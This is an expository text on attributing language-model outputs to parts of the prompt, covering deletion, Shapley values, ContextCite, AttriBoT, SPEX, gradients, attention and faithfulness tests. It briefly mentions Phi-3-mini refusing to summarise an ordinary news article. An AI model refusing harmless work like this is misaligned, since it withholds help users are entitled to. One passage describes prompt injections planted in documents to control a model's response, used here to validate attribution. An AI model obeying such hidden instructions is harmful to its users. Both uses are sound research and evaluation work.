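For long answers, where exact matches are rare, an experimenter can score the similarity of two texts by counting shared words, or by having a separate model turn each text into a vector and measuring the distance between the vectors. Both methods give a graded score from the returned text alone, but similar wording is a poor guide to whether the answer changed. Contradictory answers such as "The patient has angina" and "The patient does not have angina" share most of their words, while synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share none.

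An experimenter can interpret a similarity of 0.8 after a deletion only by comparing it with the similarity between answers to the full prompt. If pairs of those answers also average 0.8, the deletion had no measurable effect on the text.

The model can also write its confidence beside its answer, as ChatGPT did in Huang and colleagues' study. This takes little extra computation and needs no judge, but the number is generated text and may not equal the probability the model gives to its answer. Models also tend to write rounded figures, so the number often stays the same after a deletion.

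### When the model reasons before it answers

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can repeat information that the experimenter later deletes from the prompt. Suppose the model's reasoning includes "The patient reports chest pain on exertion, which suggests angina". The experimenter deletes chest pain from the patient's record in the prompt, keeps the reasoning and measures the probability of "angina" again. The symptom is still in the input as part of the reasoning, so the deletion score will probably be close to zero. But the model might never have written that sentence if the symptom had been missing from the record.

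Holding the reasoning fixed measures only the record's direct effect on the answer. This can show whether the record influences the answer other than through the written reasoning. But it is the wrong measure for the claim that the diagnosis depended on chest pain, because it excludes any effect that chest pain had through the reasoning.

One apparent remedy is to use the reasoning and the answer together as the target, adding up the log-probabilities of all their tokens. The symptom then gets a higher score, because removing it from the record makes the sentence about chest pain less likely. But as Walker and Ewetz point out, this sum gives every generated token the same weight, so a digression about the patient's diet would count as much as the step that led to the diagnosis.

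The experimenter can avoid this problem by deleting the unit and having the model reason again before it answers, as Zhou and colleagues do for each of their four answers. The comparison then includes every way the unit could have affected the answer. This method also works when a provider hides the reasoning, as with the commercial models they tested.

Regeneration takes a lot of compute, because each new answer can involve thousands of tokens of reasoning. Testing just two units under the rule requires eight extra answers. Using a single extra answer takes less compute, and Zhou and colleagues found that it reproduced their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is optimistic, because the answer was one of the four used to determine each label. Regeneration is also awkward for agents, which use tools over many steps. Removing one tool's output can change which tools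 the model calls next, so the two runs may no longer involve the same task.

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, keeps the original reasoning and traces influence through it. An attribution method such as deletion first scores how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence in the prompt and the reasoning. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

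Suppose the prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning before its answer. The reasoning depends equally on A and B, at 0.5 each. The answer depends on the reasoning at 0.9, on B at 0.1 and on A at 0. The direct scores suggest that A did not matter. With the path through the reasoning included, the totals are:

A: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

B: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

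For longer reasoning, the total influence is **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + …, where **A** is the table of all these rescaled scores and each successive power adds the paths with one more step. The sum equals **A**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹, where **I** is the identity matrix, so a program can compute it directly.

Walker and Ewetz found that CAGE raised coverage of the necessary sentences in the padded maths problems by 40% on average and by up to 134%, with improvements in 17 of 20 comparisons. The three losses were small and all involved gradient-based methods. When deletion was scored by the drop in log-probability, coverage rose from at most 0.26 to between 0.42 and 0.44. When it was scored by Kullback-Leibler divergence, coverage rose to between 0.45 and 0.50. The choice of output measure therefore mattered much less once CAGE included the paths through the reasoning.

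They also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE performed best in all of these tests, with average improvements of 11% to 16%, depending on the dataset. Because the tests score the original output, they do not show what the model would have answered if it had reasoned again.

CAGE makes some strong simplifications. It drops negative influence, so a sentence that counted against the answer gets no negative score. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative influence, but the signs flipped along the paths and the totals became unstable. Multiplying along paths also assumes that influence passes through the reasoning linearly. The scores of the prompt sentences always add up to 1, so they cannot show that the answer came mostly from what the model learned in training.

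Regeneration is the more direct test of the claim that a diagnosis depended on chest pain, because it shows whether the model reaches the same diagnosis without the symptom. However, it measures what the model usually does, which can differ from what it did in one run. In one case that Zhou and colleagues examined, the model did not recognise the phrase "Quality Vandal" and relied on a search result in its reasoning. Without the search result, three of four new runs gave the same answer, so the rule labelled it non-influential, even though the model had used it in the original run.

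## Combining many deletions into one attribution

If the patient's account and the nurse's note both mention chest pain, deleting either one alone will probably change little, but deleting both could change the diagnosis. Leave-one-out never deletes both, so finding such effects requires deleting several units at a time and then working out how much each contributed.

### Where leave-one-out fails

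Suppose a prompt contains three sentences, A, B and C. A and B each state the answer, and C is irrelevant. The log-probability of the answer is −0.1 if A or B is present and −3.1 if neither is. Removing A leaves B, so the deletion score of A is −0.1 − (−0.1) = 0. B and C also score 0, yet removing all three sentences lowers the log-probability by 3. A's zero score is therefore weak evidence against a self-explanation that cites A.

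Now suppose the answer needs both A and B. The question might be where a film's director was born, with A naming the director and B giving the director's birthplace. The log-probability is −0.1 if both are present and −3.1 otherwise. Removing either one lowers it by 3, so leave-one-out gives 3, 3 and 0. These scores add up to 6, twice the effect of removing everything, because A and B are each assigned the full loss.

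### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who cooperate. In a prompt, the players are the sentences, which are added one at a time, starting from none. A sentence's Shapley value is the change in f when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. When A and B each state the answer, A adds 3 in the half of the orders where it comes before B, and 0 in the other half, where B has already supplied the answer. A's average is therefore 1.5, and so is B's. C never adds anything, so it gets 0.

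The formula groups together all the orders in which the same units come before unit i:

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of units, S runs over every set of units that excludes i, |S| is the size of that set, and f(S) is the output measure when the prompt contains only the units in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. For A, the sets are the empty set, {C}, {B} and {B, C}:

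φ(A) = ⅓ × 3 + ⅙ × 3 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅓ × 0 = 1.5

Shapley values always add up to the effect of removing everything, which is 3 here. But they would also be 1.5, 1.5 and 0 if the answer needed both sentences, because A would then add 3 only when it comes after B, which happens in half of the orders. So removing a sentence with a Shapley value of 1.5 can either change nothing or lose the answer.

The exact calculation needs one run for every possible set of units. For 20 units, that is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs, compared with 21 for leave-one-out, and would take about twelve days at one run per second. Miglani and colleagues describe the usual workaround, averaging over a random sample of deletion orders. Fifty orders of 20 units take about 950 runs.

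For the prompt about Dave, the lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, this method gave the city a score of 1.08 for "golfing", his occupation 0.76 and the state 0.61. Unlike leave-one-out, sampling deletion orders also measures what the city adds when the state is missing, and what the state adds when the city is missing.

### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, treats attribution as a regression problem. It creates many copies of the input with random units missing, runs the model on each copy, and looks for weights that predict the results:

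f ≈ b + w(A) z(A) + w(B) z(B) + w(C) z(C)

Each z is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weights w are the attribution scores. In the example where A and B each state the answer, there are eight possible copies. If they all count equally, the best weight for A is the average of f over the copies with A minus the average over the copies without it, which is −0.1 − (−1.6) = 1.5. B also gets 1.5 and C gets 0, the same as their Shapley values.

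The two methods give different results when more sentences repeat the answer. If five sentences each state it, each has a Shapley value of 3/5 = 0.6. In the linear fit, a sentence matters only in the copies that lack the other four, one copy in sixteen, so its weight is 3/16, or about 0.19.

Checking the regression's predictions also shows that separate weights for A and B do not describe the language model well, which the scores alone do not show. With b = −2.35, the fitted model predicts −2.35 when both A and B are missing, −0.85 when one is present and 0.65 when both are present. The true values are −3.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Every prediction is off by 0.75, and 0.65 is impossible because a log-probability cannot be positive.

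### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted this approach to text that a language model generates from a supplied context, such as an article. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Draw random ablations, which are copies of the context with some sentences missing. Each sentence has an even chance of staying in.
3. Compute the probability p of the original response after each shortened prompt. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit.
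4. Fit a linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. The weights are the attribution scores.
5. Use the fitted model to predict the results of some ablations held out from step 4. If it ranks them poorly, the scores are not trustworthy.

Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are sentences. LASSO can need fewer if only a few sentences matter, because the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. With 32 ablations, ContextCite found two sentences mainly responsible for the response. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model was a good fit.

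Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in the response's log-probability. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity, and up to 256 ablations could improve it further. Leave-one-out needs one ablation per sentence, so ContextCite saves more computation on longer texts. At 32 ablations, it needed about as many as leave-one-out on one dataset's news articles, which averaged 32 sentences, but far fewer on another's Wikipedia articles, which averaged 166.

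These tests compare attribution methods with each other. A more independent check is to plant a known cause in the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to control the model's response. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B with one type of injection, and in 90% of cases on a set of only twenty handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini. One apparent miss was arguably correct, because the model gave the same refusal whether or not the injected string was present. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire.

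Random ablations detect redundancy only if they sometimes remove every copy of the information. On average, two given sentences are both missing from 8 of 32 ablations, but five are all missing from only one, so ContextCite could easily miss their joint effect. The same problem arises when an answer needs five sentences at once, because all five are present in only one ablation on average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sentences repeat the same information, which is one reason for the held-out check.

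On questions about short passages, the method also predicted the ranking of ablations less accurately when the units were words than when they were sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

### Shortcuts for long prompts

Leave-one-out is still useful when redundancy is not a concern, but each run on a long prompt takes a lot of computation. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation.

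The first is to reuse computation. Since later text cannot affect the model's internal values for earlier tokens, removing the 30th sentence leaves the values for the first 29 unchanged, so a program can store and reuse them. This halves the computation in theory and made leave-one-out 1.6 times as fast in practice, with no loss of accuracy apart from small rounding errors.

The second is a coarse-to-fine search, which scores whole paragraphs and then scores sentences only within the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a text has ten paragraphs of four sentences each. Ordinary leave-one-out takes 40 runs on 39 sentences each, so the model processes 1,560 sentences. Removing each paragraph in turn takes 10 runs on 36 sentences each. If the experimenter then keeps only the best two paragraphs, removing each of their sentences in turn takes 8 runs on 7 sentences each. The total is 416 sentences, a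 little over a quarter of the leave-one-out total.

This search assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97. The search can still fail when sentences are redundant. If sentences A and B both state the answer but are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score zero and the search may discard them. If A and B are in the same paragraph, that paragraph scores 3, but A and B then each score zero.

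A third shortcut is to score the large model's answer with a smaller model from the same family. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Small models from other families did somewhat worse. A safer variant uses the small model only to shortlist sentences, which the large model then scores. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of those with unusually large scores in the 70-billion-parameter model.

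Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. At that speed, agreement with the sentences people had marked as important in HotpotQA was 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues also found that AttriBoT matched exact leave-one-out scores as well as ContextCite did, using a small fraction of the compute. That comparison favours AttriBoT, because ContextCite is not designed to reproduce leave-one-out and should give different scores when sentences are redundant. AttriBoT reproduces the scores of zero that leave-one-out gives redundant sentences, so Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicate text beforehand. For checking a self-explanation, it seems better to keep the original prompt and delete all copies of the duplicated text together.

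Scores from a small model describe what that model depended on, so they are a poor basis for judging the large model's self-explanation. Another shortcut is to train attention weights to predict the results of deletions. Its scores should be treated with the same caution because they are predictions rather than measured results.

### Coarse-to-fine attribution in MExGen

AttriBoT's search discards low-scoring paragraphs. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes MExGen, a method that keeps the whole text. MExGen scores sentences first, splits the most important ones into phrases or words, and then scores everything again, including the sentences it left whole. A doctor using it on a patient's record could see that one sentence about medication mattered and then find out whether the drug or the dose was responsible, without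 scoring every word in the record.

MExGen can use leave-one-out or two methods that remove combinations of units. L-SHAP is a local version of the Shapley value that removes only units near the one it is scoring. C-LIME fits a linear model as LIME does, but removes only a few units at a time and limits the number of runs, for example to ten per unit. Both keep the altered text closer to the original than ContextCite's ablations, which remove about half of it. But they can miss redundancy. If two units, A and B, carry the same information but are far apart, L-SHAP always leaves B in place while scoring A, and C-LIME rarely removes both.

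Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the methods by removing the highest-scoring text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and tracking how much the output changed. Higher numbers are better. PartitionSHAP, the default text method in a widely used library for Shapley values, gives one score to each cluster of tokens.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
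| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat leave-one-out in every comparison, but by only 0.3 to 3.4 points. Leave-one-out beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five comparisons. The division into sentences and phrases may therefore account for much of MExGen's advantage over PartitionSHAP. All three models are old and small by current standards.

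When a service returns only text, MExGen can use text similarity as f. Among the similarity measures tested on DistilBart's summaries, BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words, came closest to reproducing the log-probability attributions. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought the BERTScore version explained the model better than the log-probability version did, though this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

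### Scoring interactions

A single number per unit cannot separate redundancy from joint need, but an interaction score can. For two units, it measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

I(A, B) = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The table applies this to four invented cases. In all of them, the log-probability is −0.1 when both A and B are present. C is irrelevant and always scores 0.

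| How the answer depends on A and B | Leave-one-out for A and B | Shapley values for A and B | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1.5 on its own | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | −3 |
| Both are needed | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| One without the other reverses the answer | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last case resembles the double negative in "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Deleting only "never" or only "fails" turns the praise into criticism. If the model still classifies the sentence as positive when both are deleted, each word's effects cancel in the Shapley average. So averaging over many deletions can hide an effect that leave-one-out finds.

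Testing one suspected pair takes only four runs. Searching for unknown interactions is much harder, because 100 units contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Methods that score every combination become impractical at about 20 units. SPEX relies on most combinations having almost no effect. It chooses its deletions using an error-correcting code, a tool normally used to recover a message from a noisy signal. The pattern of changes in the output then shows which combinations matter, without a separate test for each. This works for up to about 1,000 units, but takes roughly 20,000 runs for 100 units.

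Kang and colleagues report that SPEX predicted the effects of random deletions about 20% better than methods with one score per unit. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. In a version of the trolley problem where the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found an interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two mentions of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar puzzle. This is plausible, but the interaction does not establish it.

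Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They noticed that when a large group of units has a strong interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. In their tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one member from a strong interaction were also among the strongest. ProxySPEX removes random sets of units, trains decision trees to predict the model's output from the remaining units, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Decision trees suit this pattern because they build up combinations one unit at a time.

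ProxySPEX predicted the effects of random deletions about 15% to 25% better than a LASSO fit, the kind of model that ContextCite uses. The LASSO fit stopped improving with more runs, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This suggests that interactions matter on long inputs, although two of the four datasets used words as units, and linear fits tend to be weaker for words. Both SPEX and ProxySPEX measure success on copies with about half of the units masked, where the objection that the inputs are unfamiliar to the model is most serious. A method can predict a model's behaviour on such copies without revealing much about its behaviour on the complete prompt.

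The results are also hard to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to preserve the trees' accuracy on two datasets, and they acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. ProxySPEX also performs worse when strong interactions are not accompanied by strong interactions among fewer features.

### Choosing a method

The table compares how much compute each method needs when each run scores a fixed answer. The ranges for ContextCite and ProxySPEX come from the numbers of runs their developers tested.

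| Method | Runs for 20 units | Runs for 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 101 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | 32 to 256 |
| C-LIME with ten runs per unit | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| ProxySPEX | about 170 to 690 | about 1,300 to 5,300 |
| Shapley values from 50 random orders | about 950 | about 4,950 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ |

With four new answers for every altered prompt, as in Zhou and colleagues' rule, 32 ablations require 128 answers.

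A reasonable rule is to start with leave-one-out, treat units that state the same fact as one, and add a run with all the units removed. If the deletion scores add up to roughly the effect of removing everything, they show little sign of redundancy or joint need, although the two can cancel each other out. A much smaller sum points to redundancy, and a much larger one to joint need or to effects that cancel. If the experimenter suspects a specific pair, deleting both together is the next step that takes the least compute.

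If the experimenter has no particular pair of units in mind, ContextCite is a good choice when the units are sentences or documents and only a few are likely to matter. If its held-out predictions are poor, more ablations may help. If more ablations do not help, ProxySPEX can search for interactions, and the experimenter can confirm the strongest ones by deleting those units from the complete prompt. Exact Shapley values are practical for up to about ten units, which require 1,024 runs, and are most useful for dividing the total effect among the units.

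For very long prompts, a coarse-to-fine search or a smaller model can narrow the candidates first. The final deletions should still use the complete prompt and the model that gave the answer.

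## How deletion differs from gradient and attention attributions

The methods described so far all run the model on altered text. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can also use gradients or attention weights to compute attributions from the original text, which is usually much faster. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed several methods on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Attention took 0.3 seconds per review, plain gradients 0.6 and integrated gradients 6.5. Value Zeroing, which zeroes token representations and needs many runs, took 45 seconds.

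The faster methods measure different things, so they are not simply cheaper versions of deletion.

| Attribution | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | How does the output change if the unit is absent? | Inputs and outputs |
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if the unit's representation changes very slightly? | One backward pass through the model |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the change in output builds up through this unit on a path from a baseline to the actual input? | Several backward passes |
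| Attention weight | How much did the model read from this position? | The model's internal weights |

### Gradients and saturation

Nobody can change the word "superb" by 1%, but a model converts each token into a vector of numbers, and those numbers can change by any amount. If x(i) is one of these numbers, its gradient is the slope

g(i) = ∂f/∂x(i)

Each token has many such slopes. To get one score per token, an experimenter has to combine them, for example by adding up their absolute values.

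A gradient can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Suppose f(x) = min(1, 2x), where x = 1 means that a unit is present and x = 0 means that it is absent. The output rises until x reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 1 is 0. Deleting the unit changes x from 1 to 0, which gives a difference of f(1) − f(0) = 1. Similarly, when a model is almost certain that a review is positive, a tiny change to the vector for "superb" may barely affect the probability, even if deleting the word would change the label.

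Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline input b, often all zeros, to the actual input x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) at [b + α(x − b)] dα

In the example, the slope is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the score is 1 × (2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

Integrated gradients always agree with deletion for a single input if both use the same baseline, but they can differ when there are two inputs. Suppose f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both deletion scores are 0. On the path integrated gradients use, both inputs rise together from 0 and the output reaches 1 halfway, so each input gets 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore split the credit between redundant inputs, much as Shapley values do.

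However, the path used in integrated gradients passes through vectors partway between the baseline and a real word's embedding. These vectors don't correspond to any text, so integrated gradients is open to the same objection as deletion, that it gives the model unfamiliar inputs.

### What attention weights measure

Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions in a language model. A model has many attention heads in each layer. To compute its output at one position, a head compares a query vector q from that position with a key vector k(i) from each available token. It then converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

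λ(i) = exp(q·k(i)/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·k(j)/√d)

Here d is the dimension of the vectors. The head's output is Σᵢ λ(i)v(i), where the value vector v(i) holds the information that the head takes from token i.

Removing a token with a large attention weight can leave the model's answer unchanged. Suppose an attention head gives tokens A and B weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and both tokens have a value of 2. The head's output is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2. If A is deleted, the model recomputes the weights and B gets a weight of 1. The output is still 2 because B supplies the same information. Deleting a token may also have no effect if its value vector contains nothing that later layers use for the answer.

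Huang and Chan ruled out the first explanation by also running their tests with the attention weights fixed at their values from the original input. In the example, zeroing A's value with the weights fixed lowers the output from 2 to 0.2, because A's weight cannot shift to B. Several gradient methods still did consistently better than raw attention in these tests. Huang and Chan conclude that some of the words a model attends to have little effect on its output.

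### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarises early criticism of using attention weights to explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance. They could also often change the weights without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that attention weights helped predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predicted it better.

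Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that finding other attention weights that give the same output shows only that more than one explanation is possible. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each input, whereas a fair comparison would need a trained model that produced the alternative weights consistently.

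The reply is a good answer to the claim that attention can never explain an output, but it gives little support to using a raw attention weight to predict the effect of deletion. The debate also centred on recurrent networks with a single attention layer, while current language models have many layers with many heads each. Experiments can determine whether some combination of those heads predicts the effects of deletion.

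### AT2

Cohen-Wang, who also led the work on ContextCite, tested this with Chuang and Madry. Their method, AT2, gives each head a learned coefficient that reflects how useful it is for attribution:

score(i) = Σ over layers l and heads h of θ(l, h) × A(i, l, h)

A(i, l, h) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to unit i, summed over the unit's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. Setting every θ equal gives plain average attention.

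To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, removing tokens rather than sentences. They then adjusted θ so that the scores best predicted the changes in the answer's probability. AT2 needs no further ablations for a new answer.

An example from a football report shows why heads need different coefficients. Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 21 yards when asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated text. Average attention gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. AT2 gave high scores to relevant tokens, as did ContextCite's procedure with 256 ablations.

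Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries, question answering and the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring units, and how well the scores predicted which random ablations would have larger effects. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and roughly matched ContextCite with many ablations. It did so even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention performed poorly.

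Computing AT2's scores took less than half the time of one forward pass, while ContextCite needed at least 32 passes to reach similar accuracy. Training AT2 took about 64,000 forward passes, so it starts to save computation after explaining about 2,000 answers. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so AT2 may need to be trained only once per model.

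AT2 has two weaknesses that come from attention itself. First, it adds up separate scores, so it misses interactions between units. Second, a model attends to text before it picks a token. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although only one will appear in the answer.

Attention can do better than deletion at finding where information came from. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares the two on conversations in which models use tools. On one dataset, attention-based scores found 89.5% to 94.1% of the events where a piece of information originated. ContextCite, which uses deletion, found 83.2% to 84.5% and needed 64 forward passes instead of one. This fits what attention weights measure, which is where the model reads from. If two tool outputs contain the same date, the model can read it from one of them, but deleting that output would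 change little because the date is still in the other.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers usually compare attributions with two tests, which the benchmark ERASER (DeYoung and colleagues, 2020) made standard. Both start with the highest-scoring units, such as the top 20% of tokens:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top units)

sufficiency = f(the top units alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output f(x) when the top units are removed, and sufficiency is the output that remains when only those units are kept. A good attribution should score high on both. Some papers instead report sufficiency as a loss, f(x) − f(the top units alone), so lower is better.

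Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree for the same reasons that leave-one-out fails. If sentences A and B each state the answer, an attribution that ranks A first scores perfectly on sufficiency but zero on comprehensiveness, because B still supplies the answer after A is removed. If the answer requires both sentences, removing A loses the answer, but keeping only A is not enough to produce it.

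Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore combine the two scores by taking the square root of their product. They measure accuracy rather than log-probabilities and divide each score by the accuracy that the full context adds. In one test on Llama 3 8B, the two segments that the TokenShapley method ranked highest recovered 59% of that added accuracy on their own, but removing them lost only 19%, giving a combined score of 0.33.

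### Circularity

Both tests remove text, so they favour attributions that were built by removing text. If a test removes one token and records the drop in log-probability, no method can score higher than leave-one-out, which ranks tokens by that same drop. Huang and Chan note that Value Zeroing should have a similar advantage in deletion tests that measure the change in probability. AT2 was also trained on ablations and then tested on them.

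Trinh and colleagues argue that removal tests can hide a shared failure. They trained models on some of the passages that later appeared in the prompt, so that the models could answer without reading them. On Llama 3 8B, four attribution methods ranked the passages quite differently before and after this training, with an agreement of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues see this as unfaithful, because a passage still supports the answer even when the model already knows what it says. But a low score for such a passage is correct if the goal is to find out whether the answer depended on having it in the prompt.

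That suggests a partial reply to the circularity objection. When the question is what the model would do without some text, a deletion test measures the right thing, and deletion's good results on it are not suspicious. The objection is much stronger when someone uses the same test to claim that deletion gives the best account of the model's internal processing. That claim needs other evidence, such as the test in which ContextCite had to find planted prompt injections.

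Another reply is to fix the tests. Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, had proposed softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the whole list of scores. The soft sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the vectors of the other tokens to zero. Huang and Chan found that this rewards methods for giving high scores to many tokens. On film reviews with Llama, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for Value Zeroing to 80 for random scores. Random scores beat attention, four gradient methods and Value Zeroing on sufficiency, apparently because they kept more of the review.

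Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens, π:

(1/m) Σᵢ s(i)^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and s(i) is the score of token i. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 keep half of the tokens on average, and squaring them to 0.64 and 0.04 lowers this to 34%. The test is repeated for values of π from 5% to 95%, and the results are summarised as the area under the curve.

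With this correction, random scores came last on average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral. But on comprehensiveness they averaged 0.779 for Llama, slightly ahead of attention (0.768), Value Zeroing (0.766) and ReAGent (0.761). Value Zeroing and ReAGent both work by altering the input, so methods of this kind don't necessarily score well on a test that also alters the input. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients and attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. No method was clearly best on sufficiency.

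### Comparing attributions with random tokens

One way to check a deletion score is to delete irrelevant text of the same length. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, extend this check to whole attributions. They keep the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranks highest, remove the rest, and measure how much of the original prediction remains. They then do the same with 50 random sets of equal size. The attribution's win rate is the share of these random sets that it beats, so a rate of 50% is no better than chance.

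One removal method deletes the tokens an attribution did not select. Another, retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other examples after filtering out those that suggest a label. In one illustration, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". With everything else deleted, the score is 0.72, so the two words retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the prediction and beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. With retrieval infill, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score falls to 0.61, and the win rate falls to 68%.

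Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient attributions on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, for 56 combinations of method, model and dataset. When they removed text by deletion, the attributions did worse than random in 18 of the 56. Fourteen of these were gradient attributions, which tended to give the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", and miss the words that mattered for the task. Only two of the 18 had win rates against random below 40%, so most were only a little worse than random.

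The removal method sometimes reversed the result. The table gives four of the win rates. In e-SNLI, the model judges how one sentence relates to another.

| Model and task | Attribution | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

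Changing the removal method moved five of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend using at least two removal methods and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts.

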